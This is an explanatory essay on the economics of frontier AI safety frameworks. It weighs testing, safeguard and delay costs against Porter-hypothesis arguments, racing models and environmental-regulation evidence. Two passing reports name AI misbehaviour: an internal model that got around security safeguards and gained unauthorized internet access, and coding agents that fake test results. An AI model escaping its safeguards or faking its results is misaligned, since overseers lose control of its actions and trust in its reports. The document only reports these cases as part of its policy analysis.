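# Do pre-committed safety protocols speed up or slow down frontier AI development?

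## What safety protocols require and what it means for them to cost time or money

Frontier AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Many companies that build them have written down which tests a new model must pass, and which safeguards and approvals it needs, before they train it further or release it. A written procedure like this, adopted before the model exists, is a pre-committed safety protocol, and the public document that sets it out is the developer's safety framework. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023.

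Safety protocols seem likely to cost time and money, because testing takes weeks and safeguards take engineers to build. But in the economics of environmental regulation, some argue that a well-designed rule can prompt enough innovation to repay its own cost. Weighing these two views requires knowing what a protocol makes a developer do and what the developer would have done without it.

### From training to release

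A developer makes a model in two main steps. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict text, code and images from a huge dataset, using thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. In post-training, the developer turns the network into a usable assistant or agent through worked examples, ratings, and trial and error on rewarded tasks. Employees usually get the model first and use it to write code and run experiments, which the industry calls internal deployment. The developer later releases the model to the public through an app or an interface that other companies' software can call, then keeps running it and watching for misuse.

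Protocols attach conditions to these steps. The evaluation group METR, which introduced the idea in 2023, compared the twelve frameworks that existed at the time in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of oversight. Nine contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stricter safeguards. The exceptions are Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

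A model crosses one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Testers can't establish this with a quiz alone. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Anthropic ran trials of how much access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, helped novices, and also tested how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.

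Anthropic plans a fixed set of safeguards for a model over the threshold. Separate AI models called classifiers screen conversations for dangerous content, though trusted users can get exemptions. Hired testers and paid bug hunters look for ways around the classifiers, and security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, from theft.

The decision to go ahead then needs sign-off. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) describes a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees compliance at Anthropic. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the risk assessment if the decision rests partly on how little risk the model adds to what already exists. Finally, the developer publishes a report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is typical, with sections on internal deployment, dangerous capabilities, and tests by outside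 organizations, including the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Anthropic also publishes periodic reports on its models as a group, and its *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review that takes place before employees get a new model.

Safety protocols can delay a model's release or slow its development, depending on when they require safeguards. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development for models with "Critical" capability. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some work on its coming Astra model in August 2026 after it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. The model came out about a month later, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

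### Chosen rules, legal duties and case-by-case review

Arguments about "AI safety rules" often run together three arrangements with quite different costs.

A company that adopts its own protocol writes the rules, judges whether it has met them, and can change them. An outside review found that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

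A law can require companies to have a safety protocol without dictating its content, and California's Senate Bill 53 mostly leaves the content to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own risk practices and public bodies check their claims.

In case-by-case review, an official or executive assesses one model and decides without a standing rule. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how, on June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had no published threshold from which it could have predicted the directive.

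Twelve developers had published their own safety frameworks by the end of 2025. As of late 2026, California requires large frontier developers to have one, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Federal review of individual models depends mainly on developers' consent. Five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) have agreements for government testing before release, and a June 2026 executive order added only a voluntary scheme.

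The same company can face all three at once, so a delay at a company with a protocol may have another cause. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the choice proactive and not a response to any incident. It looks more like an executive decision about one model than a delay triggered by a protocol.

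### What counts as a cost and what counts as a saving

The easiest cost to see is direct spending on the staff, computing time and outside contracts that go into tests, safeguards and security. Much of this money goes to staff. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that over 100 Anthropic employees were moving to safety work. The full expense is more than their salaries, because the company also gives up whatever they would have built.

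Delay cost is what a developer loses by training or releasing a model later than it otherwise would. The loss depends on which step is delayed. If release is delayed, the company loses sales and perhaps its lead over rivals, but its researchers may keep using the model, so development need not slow. If internal deployment is delayed, the researchers go without a tool. If pre-training is delayed, every later step is too, unless the company makes up the time. News reports don't clearly distinguish these delays. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the November decision as a hold on public release and staff use, while Lotz describes it as a hold on pre-training. The passages Johnson quotes from Amodei do describe separate pauses in the release and internal use of recent models. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait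 before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, which could slow development without changing a release date.

The financial cost of a delay is harder to estimate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. That may well be true, but it is the company's own account, and any figure would depend on a guess about sales that never happened.

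Running costs start at release and last as long as the model is in use. The update log for Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a 2024 plan with four layers: access controls, classifiers that screen prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterward, and a rapid response to newly found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards. Screening takes computing power for each request, so its cost grows with the number of users. To limit that cost, one version of the plan would have a small, cheap model scan the traffic and pass only suspicious cases to a stronger one.

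A developer loses flexibility when it fixes a procedure before it knows the circumstances. For example, Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. In the policy's first year, the company finished one round three days late because the testers wanted to do it better. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, and concluded that its rules needed more flexibility in general.

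Protocols can also save time and money in at least three ways, one of which is by avoiding rework. A developer that knows well in advance that its next model may need a weapons classifier can build the classifier while the model trains, rather than discovering the need after training and holding back the finished model until the classifier is ready.

Protocols can also save time by preventing incidents that would themselves cause delays. Lotz reports that in September 2026 OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI had a protocol at the time, so a protocol saves this time only if its safeguards work.

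The remaining benefit is quicker decisions. If a company decides in advance which safeguards each level of ability requires, its managers can debate the evidence about a model without also debating the standard. This only helps if testers can measure whether a model has crossed the threshold. Otherwise, the threshold can start arguments as easily as settle them. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like."

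### The comparison that matters

Whether a protocol saves time or money depends on the baseline it is compared with. The right baseline is the review the developer would have carried out without the protocol. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model spends ten weeks in testing and approval under a protocol. Compared with no review, the protocol adds ten weeks. If the company would otherwise have spent eight weeks on improvised tests, legal advice and meetings, the protocol adds two weeks. If that improvised review would have taken twelve weeks, the protocol saves two weeks.

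The baseline, meaning the delay that would occur without a binding protocol, is probably well above zero. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its policy the commitment to pause when it cannot keep risks acceptably low, as Williams and Freund explain, but it still held back several models later that year. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, gives two developments as the background to its new safeguards: early evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold, and a separate security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Only the threshold is part of the protocol. OpenAI would probably have tightened security after the incident anyway, so attributing the whole delay to the protocol would overstate how much time it added.

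Researchers can also underestimate the expense and delay a protocol would cause if followed. Under Anthropic's older policy, reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, and Williams and Freund report the company's argument that this gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold reached. If a developer responds to such a rule by interpreting its test results in its own favor, the record will show little delay or expense because the protocol did not trigger the safeguards it was meant to.

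For a legal requirement, the baseline is what the company was already doing before the law. A company that followed its own safety framework before California required one had already taken on most of the expense, so the law adds only the extra reporting and the loss of freedom to back out.

### The three Porter hypotheses

The idea that a rule can repay its cost is named after Michael Porter, a Harvard Business School professor who argued in 1991 that environmental regulation can do so. The evidence for and against it comes from industries other than AI and mostly concerns pollution. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, argued that the idea was too unclear to test properly and separated it into three versions.

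The weak Porter hypothesis is that regulation leads firms to innovate to meet its requirements. A firm under a new constraint will look for cheaper ways to comply.

The narrow Porter hypothesis, in Jaffe and Palmer's wording, is that certain types of regulation stimulate innovation. The type Porter favored regulates outcomes rather than processes. Later economists restated the hypothesis as a comparison. *Environmental policy, innovation and performance*, for example, presents it as the claim that flexible regimes give firms a greater incentive to innovate than prescriptive ones, such as rules that name a technology. The comparative version is more useful for AI, where the current choice is between kinds of rule.

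The strong Porter hypothesis is that innovation prompted by regulation repays the cost of compliance, so that the regulated firm ends up more productive or profitable. It assumes that firms overlook profitable opportunities until a new rule makes them look. Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2011) stress in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* that Porter expected this only of well-designed regulation, and even then in many cases, not all. The innovation offset is the compliance cost that a firm recovers, in part or in full, through such innovation.

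Support for the weak version does not show that development gets cheaper or faster. Jaffe and Palmer explain that a rule only removes options from a firm, so the best profit available under the rule cannot be higher than the best profit available without it. If the firm was already choosing well, then whatever it invents in response to the rule only limits its loss.

In a hypothetical case, a rule requires a developer to screen its users' requests for weapons research, which costs $10 million a year. The developer spends $3 million on a better classifier, which cuts the annual screening cost to $5 million. The rule has led to real innovation, so the weak hypothesis holds. In that first year, the developer still pays $8 million because of the rule. This is $2 million less than it would have paid without the better classifier, and that saving is the innovation offset. The strong hypothesis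 would hold only if the work on the classifier also brought in more than $8 million, for example by improving the model itself or winning customers who would otherwise have stayed away.

Economists often measure innovation by spending on research and development, which adds to the confusion because that spending is itself an expense. A rise in it shows that firms are trying something, but the money may come out of other projects. Jaffe and Palmer cite the economist Richard Schmalensee's suggestion that compliance research is likely to displace research that could have been more profitable. At an AI developer, the scarce resources would be experienced researchers and chips, and using them for classifiers would leave less of their time for the next model.

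Porter's hypothesis also fits AI protocols imperfectly, because he wrote about rules that governments impose, while many AI protocols are self-imposed. The strong version depends on an outside shock, but managers who write their own rule have presumably already noticed whatever advantage it offers. If companies with strict protocols do well, it may be because the protocols cost them little in the first place. Companies can also rewrite their own rules when these become too expensive, so researchers will seldom observe the highest costs.

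California's law falls between a voluntary commitment and the kind of regulation Porter described. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so it can no longer abandon the framework without consequence. But the developer chooses both its thresholds and its methods, whereas Porter's regulator sets the goal and leaves only the method to the firm.

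## Economic models of how a binding rule could raise or lower costs

Porter argued in a short 1991 *Scientific American* essay that strict environmental rules often help firms compete against foreign rivals. Porter and van der Linde (1995) made the full argument in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, supporting it with examples from manufacturing. The argument has several premises, and some could hold for an AI developer even if others do not.

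### Porter's argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the claim that firms miss profitable improvements because managers have limited attention and poor information, organizations resist change, and an employee's incentives can differ from the company's. As evidence, Porter and van der Linde cite Green Lights, a program in which the US Environmental Protection Agency advised companies on efficient lighting. Nearly 80 percent of the lighting upgrades that companies reported paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not made them before joining. Because the program was voluntary, it is evidence that advice can uncover savings, but it leaves open whether a binding rule would do better.

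Porter and van der Linde also hold that pollution is usually waste. A factory that releases a solvent into the air has paid for that solvent, so cutting emissions tends to cut spending on materials. When regulations required Dow Chemical to close some evaporation ponds, the company redesigned a process for $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year.

A rule can then draw managers' attention to a likely inefficiency they had overlooked, force them to gather information, add outside pressure and make it more certain that an investment will be worthwhile. It can also stop a rival from gaining ground by holding back while everyone else invests. In 1990, for example, Raytheon had to stop cleaning its circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists at first thought this was impossible, but the replacement they found raised average product quality and lowered operating costs.

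A firm can meet a lax rule just by fitting a filter at the end of the pipe, but a strict rule forces it to redesign the process. Porter and van der Linde's boldest premise is that the savings from redesign may rise faster than the compliance cost as a rule gets stricter, so that the net cost falls and may even become a gain. They offer this as a possibility and have no measurements of it.

Finally, the rule has to be well designed. Porter and van der Linde argued that regulators should set the goal and leave the method to industry, encourage continuous improvement, and leave firms as little uncertainty as possible. They thought US environmental law often failed this standard and deterred innovation. They may be right, but requiring good design makes their argument hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a costly rule was badly designed.

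The broadest evidence Porter and van der Linde cite is a study by INFORM, an environmental research group, of 181 waste-reduction activities at 29 American chemical plants. Only one activity raised net costs. But the plants had chosen these projects, and they named waste disposal costs as a motive more often than regulation. The study is good evidence that preventing pollution can save money, but much weaker evidence that rules cause the savings. Porter and van der Linde concede that no number of cases can replace careful testing across many industries.

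### The objection from profit-seeking firms

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, replied that innovation offsets are special cases and tiny compared with the cost of controlling pollution. Like Jaffe and Palmer, they argued that a profit-seeking firm would already have adopted any profitable new process. According to the Cato Institute's *Do Environmental Regulations Increase Economic Efficiency*, they mocked the idea that firms can find lots of $10 bills lying around, and built an abstract model in which regulation cannot, as a general rule, raise profits.

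The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* reports that American spending on pollution control came to $102 billion in 1992, while estimated offsets were less than $2 billion, or under two cents per dollar spent.

Porter and van der Linde argued that numbers like these can be too high, because companies that oppose a rule tend to exaggerate its cost and economists who estimate the cost often assume that nobody will innovate. In one study of the pulp and paper industry, compliance cost $4.00 to $5.50 per ton, while the industry had forecast $16.40. The point about forecasts is fair, but compliance still cost money, so their argument supports the weak Porter hypothesis far better than the strong one.

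Reports of firms that gained from a rule can be accurate even if firms lose overall. In a simulation by the economist David Popp, firms do research in response to a rule without knowing how well it will turn out. Wagner (2006), in *The Porter hypothesis and the role of innovation*, reports that profits were higher after the rule than before it in 8 to 24 percent of the runs. A few projects are very profitable, but the average firm ends up worse off. Examples of firms that gained are therefore weak evidence of how another firm will fare.

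### Why a profitable improvement might go unmade

Economists defending Porter against this objection had to explain why a firm would pass up available profit. Each explanation relies on different assumptions, some of which fit an AI developer much better than others.

Ambec and colleagues summarize a 2006 model by Ambec and Barla in which a manager gives too much weight to the present. Innovation costs money now and pays later, so the manager keeps putting it off, even though the firm would gain. A rule that requires the investment, or makes it more profitable, overcomes the delay and raises profits, but only if the project is worth doing on commercial grounds alone and something holds the manager to it.

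This could easily happen at an AI developer. A manager may keep putting off a security upgrade that would benefit the next five models because another model is about to ship. The same manager can also put off or rewrite the company's own protocol, so the economic model supports outside enforcement more strongly than it supports a voluntary promise.

In their 2002 model, Ambec and Barla assume that only managers know what a cleaner, more productive technology would cost, and that they exaggerate the figure. The head of the firm has to pay them what is in effect a bonus to get the technology adopted. Regulation weakens the managers' bargaining position, and the firm gains if it saves more on bonuses than it spends on compliance. Executives at an AI developer probably can't judge exactly how many engineers a new safeguard needs, so some padding of estimates is plausible. But the saving can't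 exceed the padding, and it would have to cover the cost of any release delay as well as compliance.

In Robert Mohr's 2002 model, as Wagner describes it, productivity depends on accumulated experience with a technology, and what one firm learns spreads to others. A better and cleaner technology is available, but nobody has used it yet. The first firm to switch would bear the expense of learning to use it while its rivals shared the benefit, so everyone stays with the old technology. An environmental tax that favors the new one can move all the firms together and leave them more productive. The tax may still not be the best policy. Once firms have the better technology, they give up more output for each unit of pollution they avoid, so a government might reasonably allow more pollution.

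In AI safety work too, the first developer to work out how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge pays for the false starts, and others can read its reports or hire its staff. The twelve safety frameworks that METR compared have many elements in common, which suggests that methods spread between developers. But Mohr's result depends on a rule that applies to every firm. A developer that adopts a strict protocol alone is in the position of the first firm to switch, paying for experience that its rivals get cheaply.

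A similar problem can arise over quality. In a 2009 model by André and co-authors, also covered in the review by Ambec and colleagues, firms sell products that differ from one another. All of them could profit if they all raised environmental quality, but none will do it alone. A minimum standard makes them raise it together. The result depends on customers being willing to pay for the quality. Businesses would probably pay more for an AI agent that doesn't leak their data or delete their files. They have less reason to pay for safeguards against biological weapons, since most victims of an attack would be strangers to them.

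Of these four, shared learning and coordination on quality seem to fit AI developers best, and both require a rule that binds competitors. The case for a single company's voluntary protocol is mostly that it could overcome delay and padded estimates inside the company.

The premise about waste applies only partly to AI. A coding agent that fakes its test results is both unsafe and a bad product, so fixing it may well be profitable. But knowledge of biology that could help an attacker also helps medical researchers, so it isn't waste in the same way. The classifiers that developers use to block requests for such knowledge resemble a filter at the end of a pipe, which Porter and van der Linde thought was almost always a more costly solution. By their logic, the larger savings would come from changes to training that make a model both safer and more reliable.

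Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (1999) give a reason for caution about the strong hypothesis. In their model, an emissions tax can lead firms to retire old machines, which raises average productivity, but profits still fall. A developer could likewise become more efficient under a protocol and still earn less.

### What a developer gives up by deciding early

The models so far leave out option value, which is what a decision-maker gains from being able to choose later, with better information. A binding rule reduces option value, and that loss matters a great deal in a young industry.

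Suppose a developer will need one of two safeguards for its next model, each costing $10 million, and can't be sure which until training ends. If it builds one now and guesses wrong, it has to pay for the other as well, so at even odds building now costs $15 million on average. If waiting adds $3 million in delay costs, the total is $13 million, which is $2 million less. Building early is cheaper once the developer is more than 70 percent sure of its guess. Committing in advance therefore saves money only when the risks are predictable enough that rework is unlikely.

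The cost of a binding rule depends heavily on what the rule fixes. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two developers who each choose when to release an AI system that improves as they work on it. If progress is uncertain, the option to delay release after a setback is valuable. A minimum quality standard preserves that option because the developer can keep working until the system passes, but a fixed waiting period removes it if the developer has to freeze the system during the wait.

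Qi finds that such a waiting period also backfires when progress is certain. Each developer wants to start the wait before its rival, so it declares its model finished sooner. If the wait is shorter than the time the developers would have taken anyway, the release date does not move, and the public gets a less finished model. This effect depends on the model being frozen during the wait. If a developer can keep improving its model during that time, it releases a better model, but later.

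These results are hard to reconcile with Porter and van der Linde's recommendation that regulators promise to keep a standard in place for, say, five years, so that firms find it worthwhile to redesign their processes. Such a promise is sensible for a paper mill. But if Anthropic had made a five-year commitment with the first AI safety framework, in September 2023, it would be bound until September 2028, even though it found within a year that even its testing schedule needed changing.

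Commitment can still be worthwhile, for example when it settles in advance an argument over standards that would otherwise recur with every release. The time saved grows with the number of releases, as long as managers learn nothing in between that is relevant to the answer.

The other case is a promise meant to reassure someone else, such as a customer, a regulator or a rival. Such a promise works by limiting the developer's flexibility. If the developer can drop it whenever it becomes inconvenient, a rival learns nothing from it about what the developer will do under pressure. Each escape clause therefore preserves some option value but reduces reassurance, and no wording can avoid this tradeoff entirely. A developer can reduce the tradeoff by committing to a goal and a procedure for changing it, while leaving the choice of safeguards open.

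### What happens when developers compete

Reassuring a rival matters most when developers are racing. In Qi's model, the first developer to release wins the larger share of the market. Each fears coming second, so both release earlier than either would without a competitor. In Qi's numerical example, the first to release gets 70 percent of the market, and competing developers release at time 0.38, in the model's own units, while a single developer would wait until 2.40. Qi's formulas imply that if two developers both waited until 2.40, each would earn about 0.36, up from 0.15 when they race.

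Both would therefore gain from a binding agreement to wait. A promise without a penalty changes nothing, and cooperation gets harder as the advantage of being first grows. Qi also assumes that a model becomes safer as it improves, and that a perfect model does no harm. This makes sense for a chatbot that a company rushes out with too little testing, but it fits hacking or weapons knowledge poorly, because a more capable model can be more dangerous in those areas.

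Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, study a race in which developers choose between safe and unsafe work. Safe work costs more. Unsafe work is faster by a factor *s*, but carries a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns more.

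When the prize for winning the race is large, the outcome depends on the speed gained by carelessness and the risk of disaster. Two careful developers share the prize. Two careless ones finish *s* times as fast but lose their winnings to a disaster with probability *p*, so the careful pair does better when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. But a careless developer racing a careful one takes the whole prize if no disaster happens, so caution spreads only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). If careless work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are about 33 percent and 78 percent. Developers do better if they are all careless when the risk is below 33 percent, and caution spreads without intervention when it is above 78 percent. Between the two thresholds, developers would be better off if they were all careful, but they end up careless.

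A careful developer in the model can slow down a careless one as punishment or speed up another careful one as a reward, but doing either slows its own work. Punishment usually works better when risk is in the middle range. But if it slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little, it also suppresses fast work in the low-risk range, where developers would have done better without punishment. Rewards don't cause this over-regulation, but in the middle range they beat punishment only when they slow the giver a lot and speed up the recipient even more. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are safer when nobody knows the level of risk yet, and that punishment is stronger when the risk is clearly high.

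A follow-up paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), offers an approach that does not require knowing the risk. Developers choose whether to sign a safety agreement, which takes effect only if both sides agree. Only a developer that signs and then breaks the agreement faces a sanction, from the other party or from an outside institution, so one that openly declines can work as fast as it likes.

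In the simulations, developers that decline to sign the agreement prevail when risk is low. In the lower part of the middle range, those that sign, comply and punish cheats prevail. At higher risk, developers work safely without any agreement. If the sanctions are weak, some developers sign and cheat. The successful signers work unsafely when the other side refuses to sign. This resembles the view of Anthropic's chief scientist, whom Qi quotes, that restraint by one company would not help if rivals pressed ahead.

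Both papers by Han and colleagues assume that safe work is slower, so they can't settle whether protocols speed up development. They can show whether developers might benefit from a rule despite the delay. They also count only the developers' own gains and losses. Fast work in the low-risk range is "better for everyone" only if a disaster harms nobody outside the race, so a government would want caution at lower levels of risk than these models imply.

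Besides the developer and its rivals, other companies are involved. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, present an economic model in which one company, the maker, builds a general-purpose AI and another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The maker can spend money on safety first, then the specialist can, and they share the revenue. In the simplest version, revenue equals the safety level of the finished product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue evenly, the formulas give the following results.

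| Rule | Safety of the finished product | Maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Maker must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety. It pays the full cost of its own safety work but collects only half of the revenue that work brings in, so it stops early. If the law requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, slightly less than the companies' combined 0.5, the maker can stop spending on safety because the specialist must make up the difference. The product gets slightly less safe, and the specialist loses almost all of its profit.

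Minimum levels for both companies remove this temptation. Each company adds 0.50, safety doubles, and both earn more. The companies could have agreed to these levels privately, but once the maker had done its part, the specialist would have gained by doing less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues therefore call regulation a commitment device, and they suggest this may explain why some companies ask to be regulated. Under their assumptions about cost, they prove that a weak rule on the specialist alone can backfire, and that some pair of minimum levels benefits both companies, for any split that gives each a share of the revenue.

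This is the clearest case in which a binding rule benefits the companies under it. It requires customers who will pay more for a safer product and a regulator who can measure safety and enforce the minimum, but it doesn't depend on lazy managers or overlooked savings. The model also leaves out competing developers and delay, which do the most damage in the racing models.

### When a protocol would pay for itself

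This example combines these costs and benefits using invented figures, in millions of dollars, compared with the review the developer would have done without a protocol. Setting up the protocol costs 50, and each release then costs 10 in extra review and delay. An incident would cost 1,000, and the protocol lowers its chance by two percentage points, which saves an average of 20 per release. The protocol also saves 5 per release in decision time. The net gain is 20 + 5 − 10 = 15 per release, so the developer recovers the setup cost with the fourth release and is then ahead by 10.

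| Case | Review and delay | Expected loss avoided | Decision time saved | Net gain per release | Set-up repaid at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 4th release |
| Better tools halve the review cost | 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 3rd release |
| Protocol lowers the risk by only one point | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10th release |
| Developer bears only 400 of the 1,000 loss | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 17th release |
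| A rival's lead makes delay more expensive | 30 | 20 | 5 | −5 | Never |

In the case with better tools, the developer gains an innovation offset of 5 per release. This helps, but it matters less than how much the protocol reduces risk. Reducing risk by two points instead of one moves the break-even from the tenth release to the fourth, and a developer would struggle to measure either reduction. In the fourth case, most of the harm from an incident would fall on other people, so a protocol can be well worth having for society and still take 17 releases to repay the company.

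The gain would also be hard to see in the company's accounts. Over four releases, the developer spends 90 on set-up, review and delay and saves 20 in decision time, so it records a loss of 70. The other 80 in savings comes from avoiding incidents that probably would not have happened even without the protocol. A manager under pressure to cut costs could look at four releases without an incident and decide that the protocol had achieved nothing.

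With a rival in the lead, each release costs 30 and brings in 25, so the developer loses 5 per release and never recovers the set-up cost. It would break even on each release at a cost of 25. A rule that slowed the rival equally might bring the cost back below 25, because the developer would lose fewer customers while it waited.

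## Econometric studies of environmental regulation

Almost all the statistical evidence on whether rules repay their cost comes from pollution control in factories, refineries and power plants. Economists have published more than a thousand papers on the Porter hypotheses, but none of the studies described here examined an AI developer. These studies mostly support the weak hypothesis, that rules prompt innovation. Their findings conflict on the narrow hypothesis, that flexible rules prompt more innovation, and give only patchy support to the strong hypothesis, that the innovation repays the cost of the rules.

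### Research spending and patents

Jaffe and Palmer, who separated the three hypotheses, also ran one of the first large statistical analyses of them, though they said they were only describing broad patterns. They followed US manufacturing industries from the 1970s to about 1990 and used each industry's spending on pollution control to measure how strict its regulation was. They looked only at changes within each industry, because some industries always do more research than others, and they removed changes common to all industries in a given year, such as those caused by inflation or a tax change.

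Ambec and colleagues report that research spending rose by 0.15 percent for each 1 percent rise in compliance spending, but patents did not rise detectably. This is disappointing for Porter, because patents are closer to a product than research spending is. The patent data were poor, though, since the patent office sorts inventions by technology rather than by industry. If a carmaker developed a digital controller for fuel injectors, the patent would probably count toward the electronics industry.

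Researchers found a link between regulation and patents once they counted only environmental patents. Ambec and colleagues list seven such studies, including Brunnermeier and Cohen's (2003) study of US manufacturing, and all seven found that environmental patents rose with regulation. In another of the seven, David Popp found that strict limits on sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides led to a surge of patents on the relevant equipment in the United States, Germany and Japan.

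An increase in environmental patents could still displace other inventions. The best evidence comes from the European Union's carbon market, which makes factories and power stations hold a tradable allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. The market covers only installations that meet criteria such as size, so one firm can be regulated while a similar firm is not. In *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) compared such firms to estimate what the regulated ones would have patented without the market. The market raised their low-carbon patenting by as much as 10 percent without reducing their other patents.

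But firms outside the market did not patent more, so European low-carbon patenting rose by only about 1 percent overall. Judging by the two figures, regulated firms accounted for roughly a tenth of these patents. A rule can work quite well on the firms it covers and still hardly change a technology's direction if most of the inventing happens elsewhere.

*Extrusion Effect or Promotion Effect?* (Wang and Chen, 2023) found an effect of similar size in China. It compared listed companies before and after a national plan against air pollution. Green patent applications rose 5.4 percent more in the industries the plan regulated than in other industries, and the difference was larger in the areas where the plan was strictest.

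In *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 58 papers from around the world in a meta-analysis and found that environmental regulation generally increases green innovation. They describe this as confirming the overall Porter hypothesis, but green innovation is the outcome only in the weak version.

Whether the new projects are worth more than the ones they replace seems to depend on the firm. *Does green innovation crowd out other innovation of firms?* (2024) reports that green projects raised productivity more than other projects did among heavily polluting firms between the 50th and 80th percentiles of productivity. Other projects raised it more among firms with little pollution and among the least and most productive firms. This fits Porter's idea that pollution is waste, because the firms with the most waste had the most to gain by cutting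 it.

### Flexible and prescriptive rules

Most tests of the narrow hypothesis compare market-based policies, such as emissions taxes and tradable permits, with standards that set limits or name a technology. The reasoning is that a firm under a tax saves money with every further ton it cuts, while a firm that has met a standard gains nothing by going further. A firm may also meet a standard with equipment already on sale, without doing any research.

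Herzer (2025), in *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector*, compared private spending on environmental research with an OECD index of how strict each country's environmental policies are, using data on 14 countries between 1990 and 2015. In the main estimate, a one-point rise in the index for market-based policies is associated with about 38 percent more research spending. Stricter standards had no detectable effect. The result held under several changes to the method, but the sample is small, with 176 observations and only a single year from one country. It also excludes the United States, Germany, Japan and China.

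Herzer found only five earlier studies of the question, and the results of three conflict with Herzer's own. Two found that stricter standards were associated with more environmental patents, while market-based policies made no clear difference. The third found that above-average strictness in market-based policies was associated with fewer such patents. Herzer attributes these results to an older version of the OECD index, which counted subsidies for renewable power as market-based policy and government research grants as non-market policy. If the grants produced patents and the subsidies didn't, standards would appear more effective than they were. The earlier studies also counted patents from public laboratories, which environmental rules on firms are unlikely to affect.

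These criticisms weaken the three contrary results as evidence against the narrow hypothesis, but they can't explain everything. Zhang and colleagues say that their meta-analysis validates the narrow version, yet they also report that command-and-control (prescriptive) regulation drove green innovation most consistently and effectively. One plausible reason is that a firm can pay a low tax and carry on as before, but cannot easily put off a direct order. Many of the comparisons may therefore be between a strict prescriptive rule and a weak flexible one.

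Taxes and permits are a poor guide to AI, because nobody can measure the risk from a model and charge for it by the unit. A closer match is the choice between performance standards, which set a result, and technology standards, which name the method. *Environmental policy, innovation and performance* (Lanoie et al., 2011) compared the two using a survey of managers. According to Herzer's summary, performance standards made a firm more likely to have a budget for environmental research, while technology standards and environmental taxes made no significant difference. This gives some support for telling developers what level of protection they must reach and letting them choose the safeguards. But the study measured only whether a budget existed, and relied on managers' impressions of how much each policy mattered.

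Before 1990, American power plants had to use scrubbers to remove 70 or 90 percent of the sulfur, depending on the coal, and had no reason to remove more. Congress then replaced this technology standard with tradable sulfur dioxide allowances, which let plants choose how to comply. According to Ambec and colleagues, plants found other methods, such as blending fuels or switching to low-sulfur coal, and compliance cost much less than forecasters had expected. Responsibility for compliance also moved from engineers and chemists to financial executives, who treated allowances as assets. The program was still a net cost to the industry.

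### Productivity and profit

Economists usually test the strong hypothesis by measuring productivity, the output a firm gets from a given amount of labor, equipment and other inputs. Older American studies mostly found that regulation lowered productivity. For example, Gollop and Roberts (1983) estimated that limits on sulfur dioxide slowed productivity growth in fossil-fueled power generation by 43 percent in the 1970s.

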